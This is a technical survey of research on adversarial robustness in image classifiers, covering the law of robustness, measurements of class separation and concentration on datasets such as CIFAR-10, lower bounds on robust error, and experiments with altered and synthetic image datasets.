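Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a network that is accurate on unaltered test images and robust on training images, but that an attacker can fool on test images. It combines an accurate but fragile classifier with memorised answers that cover every permitted change to each training image. These answers don't help with new images, and the network learns nothing robust about the classes. Schmidt and colleagues saw similar overfitting on CIFAR-10. Li and Li also prove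 that adversarial training leads a two-layer convolutional network to this kind of memorisation on an artificial task in which one patch of each input carries the signal.

The number of parameters needed to fit the training set robustly also depends on the attack budget. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) measures the ℓ2 budget as a fraction ρ of half the distance between the closest training points with different labels. If ρ is below 1/(5N√d), where N is the number of training points and d is the input dimension, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 this threshold is about 7 in 100 million, so the result covers only negligibly small attacks.

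For larger budgets, they construct a dataset on which the network's first layer needs at least ρ² times d units when there are more examples than dimensions. With ρ = 1/2 and CIFAR-10's dimensions, this comes to 768 units and 2.4 million weights. Networks of that size are easy to train, so this bound does not explain the robust errors on CIFAR-10.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by smoothness. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the ℓ2 size of the change in its input. A small L means that no small attack can change the output much. Their theorem says that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to logarithmic factors,

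L is at least on the order of √(nd/p).

A model with about n parameters, which is usually enough to fit n examples, has an L at least on the order of √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure. For every function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value differs from its average by t or more must be at most

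2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

for some constant c. Normally distributed clouds and evenly filled spheres and cubes satisfy this condition when scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1. To fit them, a function must equal +1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the other half. By isoperimetry, the function's values cluster around their average, so it takes at least one of these two values with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that a given function fits all n examples is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

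The law is nearly tight. Placing a smooth bump of the right height around each example gives a smooth fit, and describing the bumps takes n(d + 1) numbers. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the model's weights are of reasonable size, and show that the law can fail for three-layer networks if weights are unlimited. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this assumption for two-layer networks and normally distributed data, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

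The law does not rule out small robust classifiers. It applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training earlier could avoid its conclusion. If every photograph determines its label, there is strictly no noise, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively use the error rate of good ordinary models as the noise level. The law also concerns training error and worst-case smoothness, and it is an open problem how these relate to robust accuracy on test images.

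### How large a robust ImageNet model would have to be

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The 60,000 training images have 784 pixels each but far fewer underlying dimensions. If d is replaced with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters, which roughly matches the model sizes in the experiments.

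For ImageNet, "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" uses 14 million images with about 200,000 pixel values each and assumes that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixel values. Under that assumption, the law requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robust ImageNet networks of 2021 had between 100 million and a billion. Models that large can be built, since OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, although it does not classify images and was not adversarially trained in this way.

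Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion highly speculative, and the estimate is very sensitive to the effective dimension. They cite another study that puts that dimension at about 40 for ImageNet. The law would then require only about 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had.

The number of parameters needed also depends on the size of the attack. About nd parameters are needed for a function that changes slowly over distances as long as a typical input. To resist changes of a fraction r of that length, L can be as large as about 1/r, which takes about r²nd parameters. If pixel values typically lie a quarter of their range from the average, an attack that moves every value by 4/255 changes the input by about 6% of its length. That would divide the ImageNet estimate by about 250, to between 40 and 400 million parameters. This calculation ignores constants and assumes that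 the law also holds for ℓ∞ attacks, which Bubeck and Sellke believe but have not proved.

### Weaker assumptions about the data

The factor of d depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a version for any data confined to a bounded region, but its lower bound on L is only on the order of √(n/p), so it does not rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters.

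*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers data in which large deviations from the average are rare, but not as rare as isoperimetry requires. The original law still holds as long as the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For much larger models, the limit on L weakens to about n√d/p, and for some distributions no stronger limit is possible. A smooth fit would then take about n√d parameters. For 14 million images with an effective dimension of 2,000, that is about 600 million parameters, compared with 28 billion under the original law.

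Size does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Simone Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network, one of which becomes robust once it has about nd parameters, while the other stays fragile at every size.

### Recent experiments on size and complexity

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to classifiers. The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for a classifier, because multiplying all its scores by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any answer. They use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. Under isoperimetry and label noise, a classifier that fits its training data needs about nd parameters to keep this average distance large.

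They tested the prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of four or eight layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer, all with at least 99% training accuracy. The average distance to the boundary grew with width and then levelled off. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had a standard accuracy of only about 50%, so these results may not apply to accurate image classifiers. The average distance can be large even if many images lie very close to the boundary. The distances were measured with attacks, and a stronger attack might have found shorter ones.

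Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the complexity of models without changing their size. They took CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with captions, adjusted how sharply the network's output could vary, and then trained it further on CIFAR-10. In one version, raising a scaling factor from 0.9 to 1.5 increased accuracy under a standard multi-step attack from 17.3% to 32.5%, while standard accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.7%. In another, smoothing the activation function reduced accuracy under the same attack from 41.2% to 26.6%.

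These figures are weak evidence that complexity makes networks robust. Chang and colleagues describe no adversarial training. Without it, a network's accuracy usually falls to about 0% under strong attacks of this size, as it did for Carmon and colleagues' ordinary self-trained network. The network that scored 41.2% also scored 88.3% under a closely related attack of the same size. The attacks were probably too weak to find most of the adversarial examples, and the more complex networks may only have been harder to attack with these methods.

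## Measurements of whether image datasets resemble the hard distributions

The proofs that robustness lowers accuracy assume properties that researchers can look for in real data. Some assume that classes are so close together that an attacker can move an input from one to the other, and others assume a distribution in which almost every input lies near any set of errors. Since 2019 several groups have measured these properties on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets and found little sign of either at the usual perturbation budgets. The strength of this evidence depends on how much researchers can learn about a distribution with thousands of dimensions from a few tens of thousands of images.

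### Distances between the classes

Yang and colleagues tested whether image datasets are r-separated, meaning that any two inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart. For every training and test image in four datasets, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. One of the datasets was Restricted ImageNet, which has about 258,000 training photographs in nine classes.

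| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε, the most an attacker could close by moving both images towards each other. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212, or 54 of the 255 steps, in at least one pixel value. Moving each image by eight steps would close only 16 of those 54 steps.

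The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, so the smallest distance was originally zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image from the 73,257 in the set. In Restricted ImageNet, they excluded three images that appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy ones.

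### A robust classifier for separated classes

A classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust on separated data. Yang and colleagues proved that it can also be smooth. Give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible member of class i) / r,

and choose the class with the lowest score. An input's own class has a score of 0 and every other class a score of at least 2. The scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so a change smaller than r alters each of them by less than 1 and cannot change the answer. The classifier therefore does not need abrupt changes near the data.

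Yang and colleagues trained some ordinary networks on data that included the test images, to show that such networks can represent such a classifier. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on the test images, and the SVHN and MNIST networks did almost as well. They concluded that the tradeoff seen in practice comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

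One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that real-world classes are not well separated, because ordinary photographs, unlike curated benchmark pictures, have varied lighting and objects that partly hide one another. The authors replied that r-separation does not require each class to form a tight cluster. Poor lighting makes the pictures within a class more varied, they argued, but a dim photograph of a turtle is still far in pixel distance from any photograph of a fish. The paper does warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

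The reviewer also thought the classifier impractical because it would have to compare each new image with the whole training set. The authors answered that they meant it only as a proof of existence. Even that comparison would not be enough to implement it, since they note in the paper that a rule based on the nearest training image is a different classifier for any finite sample.

### A hard distribution that passes the same test

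The main weakness of the argument is that it relies on inferring a property of the distribution from a sample. A simple check is to apply the same measurement to Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, where robustness provably conflicts with accuracy.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With that many weak features (d = 3,072) and η = 0.054, the average of the weak features predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, as before, so under a budget of ε = 2η = 0.108, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

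Now draw 50,000 points, half from each class, and look for the closest pair with opposite labels:

1. There are 25,000 × 25,000 = 625 million such pairs.
2. In one weak feature, the difference between the two points follows a normal distribution with mean 0.108 and variance 2. It is smaller than 3.85 in size with a probability of 99.336%.
3. For the points to lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 3.85, this must hold for all 3,072 weak features. The probability is 0.99336³⁰⁷², or about 1.3 in a billion. The strong features differ by at most 2, so they make no difference.
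4. Among 625 million pairs, about 0.8 should be this close. The closest pair is therefore about 3.85 apart.

This distance is 18 times 2ε, whereas the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is 3.4 times 2ε. By this test, a distribution on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust looks better separated than CIFAR-10. A larger sample would not expose the problem, because a given pair has about a 1 in 10^2,800 chance of lying within 2ε, so finding one would probably take roughly 10^1,400 points.

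The test fails because random points in thousands of dimensions are almost always far apart in at least one coordinate, whatever their labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the underlying classes are separated, but argue that any close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets and so should do little harm there. In the Tsipras task, however, the harm comes from inputs the attacker alters, not from close pairs in the sample. The altered inputs land where the other label is far more likely, even though no sample contains a point near them.

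They also argue that the Tsipras theorem does not apply to images because it requires a budget of at least twice the signal in a weak feature, while the usual budgets are far smaller than the separation. But the signal and the separation are different quantities, although the paper uses r for both. In the calculation above, the signal is 0.054 and the separation, which is half the smallest distance, is 1.9.

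An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125 within the training set, and from 0.220 to 0.098 between test and training images. They present the drop as evidence that real classes are better separated than random ones. But both distances under random labels are still above 2ε = 0.062, even though nobody can predict random labels for new images. The average distance to the nearest image with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476.

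When a finite sample is separated, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust on those particular images, even if it only memorises them. The networks trained on test images confirm this. If the test instead found many close pairs with different labels, that would show that the classes overlap. In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, where inputs lie on a line, even a small sample would reveal the problem. Images have too many dimensions for a sample to reveal it this way. Even if CIFAR-10 has only about 35 underlying dimensions, dividing each of them in half gives 34 billion cells, and there are only 50,000 training images to put in them.

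Judging by eye, changes within the usual budgets leave the object in an image recognisable. This is a better reason than the measured distances to think that images of different classes are separated at those budgets, and the distances add little to it.

### Poor generalisation

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, current training methods fail to find it. Yang and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing six methods. For each network, they searched within the budget around each test image and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change they could find. On CIFAR-10 the average was 426 for ordinary training, 26 for adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with a heavy weight on stability. Smoother networks, those with lower ratios, were generally more robust, but on MNIST the smoothest version of a small network was less robust than several rougher ones.

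The robust networks did much worse on new images than on their training images. Under a ten-step attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of training images correctly and 43.5% of test images. Its standard accuracy fell from 99.8% on training images to 83.5% on test images, while the ordinary network's fell by only 6 points.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. They tried it with adversarial training, TRADES and a method that adds the ordinary loss to the loss under attack. Each arrow in the table runs from the result without dropout to the result with it. The last column is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images, in percentage points.

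| Dataset and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust training–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7% → 93.1% | 54.2% → 57.9% | 25.7 → 6.5 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.8% → 93.5% | 58.1% → 63.2% | 23.9 → 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 49.9 → 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, combined losses | 83.9% → 85.5% | 41.8% → 40.2% | 43.5 → 33.1 |
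| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 42.7 → 26.5 |

Dropout helped in every respect on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it raised robust accuracy only for TRADES, and it made the networks from the other two methods less smooth. The best of these CIFAR-10 networks was still about 8 points less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network, which reached 93.9%. A stronger attack lowered most of the robust accuracies by 1 to 5 points.

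The SVHN results show that part of the loss is avoidable, because standard and robust accuracy rose together. But a large gap in accuracy between training and test images doesn't by itself show that the training method is at fault, because a big enough network could robustly memorise 50,000 points from the Tsipras distribution and still fail on new ones. The network size needed for new data is a separate obstacle. Li and colleagues proved that some well-separated classes require exponentially large networks.

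### Counting unavoidable errors

Close pairs also give a lower limit on every classifier's error under attack. If two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can change both into the image halfway between them, and a classifier can be right about only one. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses this fact to calculate the exact limit for two classes. It finds m, the largest number of such pairs that can be chosen without using any image twice. With N images in all, every classifier has a robust error of at least m/N on them, and some classifier achieves exactly m/N. The title refers to optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to move one distribution onto another. Here, the best way is the one that moves the smallest share of images more than 2ε.

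They applied the method to 2,000 training images each of cats and horses from CIFAR-10. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the unavoidable error was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. On MNIST, it was zero at almost every budget below 0.5, the point at which an attacker can turn any image plain grey. Against ℓ2 attacks, the robust networks' error was higher than the unavoidable error, and the gap grew with the budget. Adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 images stopped working altogether at budgets above 1.5.

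Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the calculation to more than two classes. Pairs are then not always enough, because one altered picture could have come from three or more images. Let q(v) be the probability that a classifier, which may answer at random, is right about image v under attack, and let p(v) be the image's share of the dataset. The best possible robust accuracy is the largest value of

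Σ p(v)·q(v), with q(v) ≥ 0 and Σ q(v) ≤ 1 within every group of images that could become the same picture.

Suppose three images belong to three different classes. If an attacker can make any two identical, but not all three, a random choice between the two candidates is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the best possible accuracy is one third.

At an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four among the CIFAR-10 training images, but including them did not change the estimate. For all ten classes, the unavoidable error was zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2, which are two and four times the budget RobustBench uses. The best certified networks had errors of 60% and 80% at these budgets. These errors include every image without a proof of robustness, so they may overstate how many images an attacker could make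 the networks misclassify.

Dai and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES on 3,000 pictures of planes, birds and ships. At a budget where the unavoidable error was close to zero, the networks' error stayed near 60%, and larger networks helped little. They conclude that current methods cannot fit even the training data at such budgets. Yang and colleagues found a different failure, poor generalisation, at smaller budgets.

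These limits have the same weakness as the separation test. A classifier can be fitted to the particular images in a sample, so the lowest possible error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest possible error on the distribution. A positive limit therefore suggests that some error is unavoidable on new images too, but a limit of zero is little evidence that new images can be classified without error.

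Bhagoji and colleagues' own theorem for normally distributed classes makes this plain. If feature i has mean ±μᵢ, depending on the label, and independent noise of variance 1, the lowest robust error against ℓ∞ attacks is

1 − Φ( √( Σ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² ) ).

An attacker can erase every feature whose signal is no larger than the budget. If the Tsipras task had only its 3,072 weak features, each with a mean of ±0.054, a budget of 0.054 would reduce every classifier to guessing, so the lowest possible error would be 50%. For 50,000 points from these two classes, the matching method would give an unavoidable error of zero until the budget reached about 1.9. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further limits of this kind from optimal transport, but they too depend on the true distributions, which nobody knows for photographs.

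### Classes confined to small regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the question from the other direction and ask what a distribution must look like if a robust classifier exists. Their answer is that at least one class must fit almost entirely into a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 attacks of size ε. Then some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region with a volume of at most

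C·exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of all the inputs that the classifier assigns to that class.

A robustly classified input must lie at least ε inside its class's region. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so removing a layer of thickness ε leaves very little. For example, removing this layer from an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 leaves (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume.

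For CIFAR-10, a ball centred on plain grey must have a radius of about 27.7 to contain every possible picture. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 1.8% of this radius, and with n = 3,072 the formula gives about one part in 10²⁴. This condition is easy to satisfy, since a class that used only half the range of every pixel value would fill one part in 10^925 of the space of possible pictures.

Small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require each class k to have a region Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, with at most a share γ of the class lying within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This is a weaker version of r-separation, since it allows a few mislabelled or ambiguous images, as in SVHN, with a small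 loss of accuracy.

Pal and colleagues call data of this sort concentrated. The term is easily confused with concentration of measure, which usually arises when data spread widely over a high-dimensional space. Their condition explains how images could avoid the limit in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which is uninformative for classes packed into a small part of the space. They do not measure the condition on CIFAR-10, but infer that natural images probably satisfy it because people recognise them robustly.

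### How fast a set of errors grows

The concentration theorems show that an imperfect classifier is vulnerable if every set as large as its set of errors lies close to almost all inputs. One set of that size is enough to show that a real dataset is different, if the set grows only a little when expanded to include every input an attacker could move into it. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) looked for such sets. They define intrinsic robustness as the highest robust accuracy possible for any classifier with at least a given standard error. Intrinsic robustness is higher when the set that grows least under this expansion grows more slowly.

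Nobody can search every possible set, and a complicated set may look good only because it overfits the sample. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore used simple shapes. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the densest clusters of training images with T boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. An attack of size ε enlarges this error region by shrinking each box by ε on every side. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow, with at least T⁴ images for T boxes, provided the search finds the best boxes. Their clustering method does not guarantee that it will.

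Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary. Each of their sets contains every image for which a particular weighted sum of the pixel values falls below a cut-off, such as the darkest 5% of pictures. An attacker who can darken every pixel value by eight steps adds to this set only the pictures whose average brightness is within eight steps of the cut-off, which are few if brightness varies widely. They looked for weighted sums that vary a lot between images but change little when the pixels change slightly.

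They chose this shape because it grows most slowly for certain normal distributions, where the true answer is known. On one such distribution with 784 dimensions, a set with 5% of the probability must grow to at least 25.95% under a particular attack. Their method found a set that grew to 26.4%, while the boxes grew to 89.8%. The figures below are averages for images that neither method used in its search:

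| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Growth of the error set with boxes | Growth with a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Prescott and colleagues estimate that the intrinsic robustness of CIFAR-10 to perturbations of size 8/255 is above 93.7% for classifiers with a standard error of at least 5%. The error alone limits robustness to 95%, so by this estimate concentration of measure accounts for a loss of less than 1.3 percentage points.

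Mahloujifar and colleagues had also compared their boxes with a robust network trained by Mądry and colleagues, matching its standard error. On MNIST, the network's robust error was 10.7%, close to the 8.3% of the best boxes. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust error was 53% and that of the boxes 29%, with standard errors of about 13% and 14%. Later measurements with flat boundaries found sets that grow much more slowly on MNIST too, so the small gap there was partly due to the method.

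This evidence is stronger than the separation measurements. A single weighted sum reduces each image to one number, and the 30,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images are more than enough to estimate the distribution of these numbers. A better search could only raise the estimate of intrinsic robustness. The result therefore almost rules out concentration of measure as the reason CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable.

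Passing this test does not rule out a tradeoff like that of Tsipras and colleagues, because their distribution passes it too. In the example with 3,072 weak features, 1% of inputs have a first weak feature below about −2.33. A change of 0.108 can move only another 0.3% of inputs into that region, so intrinsic robustness at a standard error of 1% is at least 98.7%. Yet the Tsipras theorem limits the robust accuracy of a classifier with that standard error to 19%. Both figures hold because intrinsic robustness uses the true-label definition and the theorem does not.

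### Taking the labels into account

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, criticise these estimates for ignoring the labels. Concentration depends only on the images, so reassigning every label at random would leave it unchanged. Reaching 93.7% on CIFAR-10 would also require a classifier that nobody would expect to learn, one that misclassifies every image in an oddly chosen set, such as the darkest pictures, and no others. Zhang and Evans show that for two normally distributed classes, the slowest-growing set lies on the far side of one class, away from the boundary, where any sensible method would find the inputs easiest to classify.

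Real classifiers tend to err on ambiguous images. Zhang and Evans measured ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, which records how groups of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define an image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If 60% of people give a picture its official label, cat, and 30% call it a dog, its label uncertainty is 0.7. A score above 1 means that more people chose a single other label than chose the official one. Over 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

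Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for slow-growing sets, allowing only those with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and a standard error of about 8%, this restriction lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. Bunzel's most robust network has since reached 75.28%, with a standard error of 6.4%.

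The 82% figure is an estimate rather than a proven ceiling. Zhang and Evans searched for unions of boxes, using half of the 10,000 test images, and a better search might find sets that grow more slowly. Changing the shape of the sets had already raised the estimate for classifiers with a 5% standard error from about 82% to 93.7%. The limit also applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are about as ambiguous as those of existing networks, and a better classifier might make different mistakes.

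Zhang and Evans also tested how much ambiguous images matter for a trained network. They took a robust network from Carmon and colleagues and let it decline to answer on the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty. Its standard accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. Leaving those images out could have raised robust accuracy to at most 60.7%, even if the network had failed on all of them. The network was still vulnerable to attack on nearly 40% of the remaining images, and people mostly agreed on what those images showed.

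## Experiments on datasets that were built or altered for the purpose

When a network fails under attack, the cause may be the distribution of images or the way the network learned from them. These causes are hard to separate with ordinary photographs because nobody knows the best robust accuracy any classifier could reach. Researchers have therefore altered images while keeping the training method fixed, or built image datasets for which they can calculate the best classifier.

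### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel values of images without changing what the images show. They trained and tested separate networks on each altered version, so no network had to cope with an unfamiliar kind of picture. On CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which turns each pixel value x into

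1/2 + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2.

Nothing changes at p = 2. Higher levels push values towards black or white, so 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8, and every value is 0 or 1 at p = ∞. Levels below 2 pull values towards mid-grey.

| Saturation level p | Ordinary training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
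| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between levels 1 and 16, the ordinary networks' accuracy varies by only about two points, while robust accuracy more than doubles.

The MNIST experiments used smoothing, which blurs the edges of the pen strokes by replacing each pixel with the larger of its own value and the average of a small block around it. Ordinary networks stayed at about 99% accuracy, but robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 fell from 95.1% on the original digits to 83.1% with the largest blocks. Rounding every pixel to black or white instead raised robust accuracy to 98.1%. With a training method that also supplies a proof of robustness, the provable robust error was 3.00% on the rounded digits and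 37.70% on the originals.

A reversible transformation of the images can change the best possible robust accuracy, because the attacker's budget applies to the transformed image. It leaves the best possible standard accuracy unchanged, because a classifier can undo the transformation first. Ding and colleagues give an example in which pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 1/2, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can fool a perfect classifier on about 6% of inputs. A reversible transformation can make the label depend instead on whether the average of all the values exceeds 1/2. With 3,072 values, the same attacker can then fool a perfect classifier on at least 92% of inputs.

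The heavily saturated pictures come close to a real-image version of the Tsipras task. At level 64, every original value above about 0.56 lands within eight steps of white, and every value below about 0.44 within eight steps of black, so an attacker can erase nearly all the shading. An ordinary network trained with the shading reaches 89.6% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network reaches 79.5%, about the same as an ordinary network trained on pictures with no shading at all. The ten-point loss seems to come from faint shading that predicts the label but that an attacker can remove. The loss would be inherent only if no classifier could label the black-and-white pictures more accurately than these networks do, and the experiment doesn't settle whether one could.

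The loss of accuracy also varied widely on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2% on the original pictures, but only from 88.3% to 87.2% on versions that an edge detector had reduced to outlines.

Ding and colleagues looked for a simple property of the data that would explain these differences and did not find one. Saturated pixels leave an attacker less room because they are already at the limit of black or white, but allowing attacks to go beyond those limits barely changed the results. Saturation also moves the classes further apart. But when they reduced the contrast of the original and rounded MNIST digits until the classes were as close together as those of the smoothed digits, robust accuracy still ranged from 91.3% for the smoothed digits to 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for the rounded ones.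 This is another reason to doubt that distances between classes indicate how robust a classifier can be.

All these networks were trained with the same method, so the results show how hard each version of the dataset was for that method. Bunzel's most robust network has since reached 75.28% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Ding and colleagues came close to that figure only on heavily saturated pictures. Much of the gap between their results on the original and saturated pictures was therefore not due to a limit set by the data.

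Robustness depends on the task as well as the images. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, averaged each CIFAR-10 picture with an MNIST digit, then trained some networks to name the object and others to name the digit. Robustness differed between the two tasks even though the pictures were of the same kind. The networks had no adversarial training and the attack took a single step, so the result concerns how quickly ordinary networks fail.

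### Faces with a known best classifier

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) built datasets for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier. They fitted a statistical model to real pictures of each class, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new pictures from the two models. Each model combines many normal distributions, each of which varies a lot in a few directions and very little in the others. The optimal classifier picks the class whose model gives the picture the higher probability. Richardson and Weiss made twelve datasets of faces and three of digits. The pictures are somewhat blurred but realistic, and the optimal classifier gets nearly all of them right.

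Whether the optimal classifier is also robust depends on how the small leftover variation compares between the classes. Suppose this variation is the same size in every component of both models, and the components have the same spread along their main directions. As the leftover variation shrinks to zero, the optimal classifier withstands, for almost all images, any change smaller than half the shortest distance between the surfaces on which the two classes lie, regardless of the number of pixels.

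If one class varies much less than the other in some direction, the optimal classifier can be vulnerable to small changes in that direction. For example, suppose each input is a single number that averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. The best rule assigns numbers within about 0.03 of zero to class 1, and it is 98.7% accurate. But an attacker can get any class 1 input misclassified by changing it by about 0.03, because values even slightly outside the usual class 1 range are far more likely to come from class 2.

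Richardson and Weiss made symmetric and asymmetric versions of their datasets. In the symmetric version of the male–female task, an attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.3 to fool the optimal classifier, enough to alter the face visibly. Adding one broad, noisy component to each class cut the average to 0.9, which is almost imperceptible.

They then trained convolutional networks on the symmetric datasets, where a robust and accurate classifier certainly exists. On all fifteen, the networks were accurate but vulnerable. These are the average changes needed in the smiling task:

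| Classifier | Average ℓ2 change that fools it |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

Making the networks wider or deeper did not help. Neither did training them on up to a million pictures, so a lack of data was probably not the cause. A support vector machine with a radial kernel learned a robust classifier from the same training data, so the fault here lay with the networks and their training. A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and a radial kernel allows that boundary to curve by basing each answer on how close a new picture is to stored training pictures.

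Adversarial training with TRADES made the networks more robust but less accurate, even though the optimal classifier for these datasets is robust without any loss of accuracy. A drop in accuracy after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that the data make such a drop unavoidable.

Richardson and Weiss imposed the symmetry when they fitted their models, so this result does not show that photographs are like the symmetric datasets. One extra component per class was enough to make the optimal classifier fragile. They report that convolutional networks were also more fragile than radial support vector machines on real images, but the optimal classifier for real images is not known, so neither can be compared with it.

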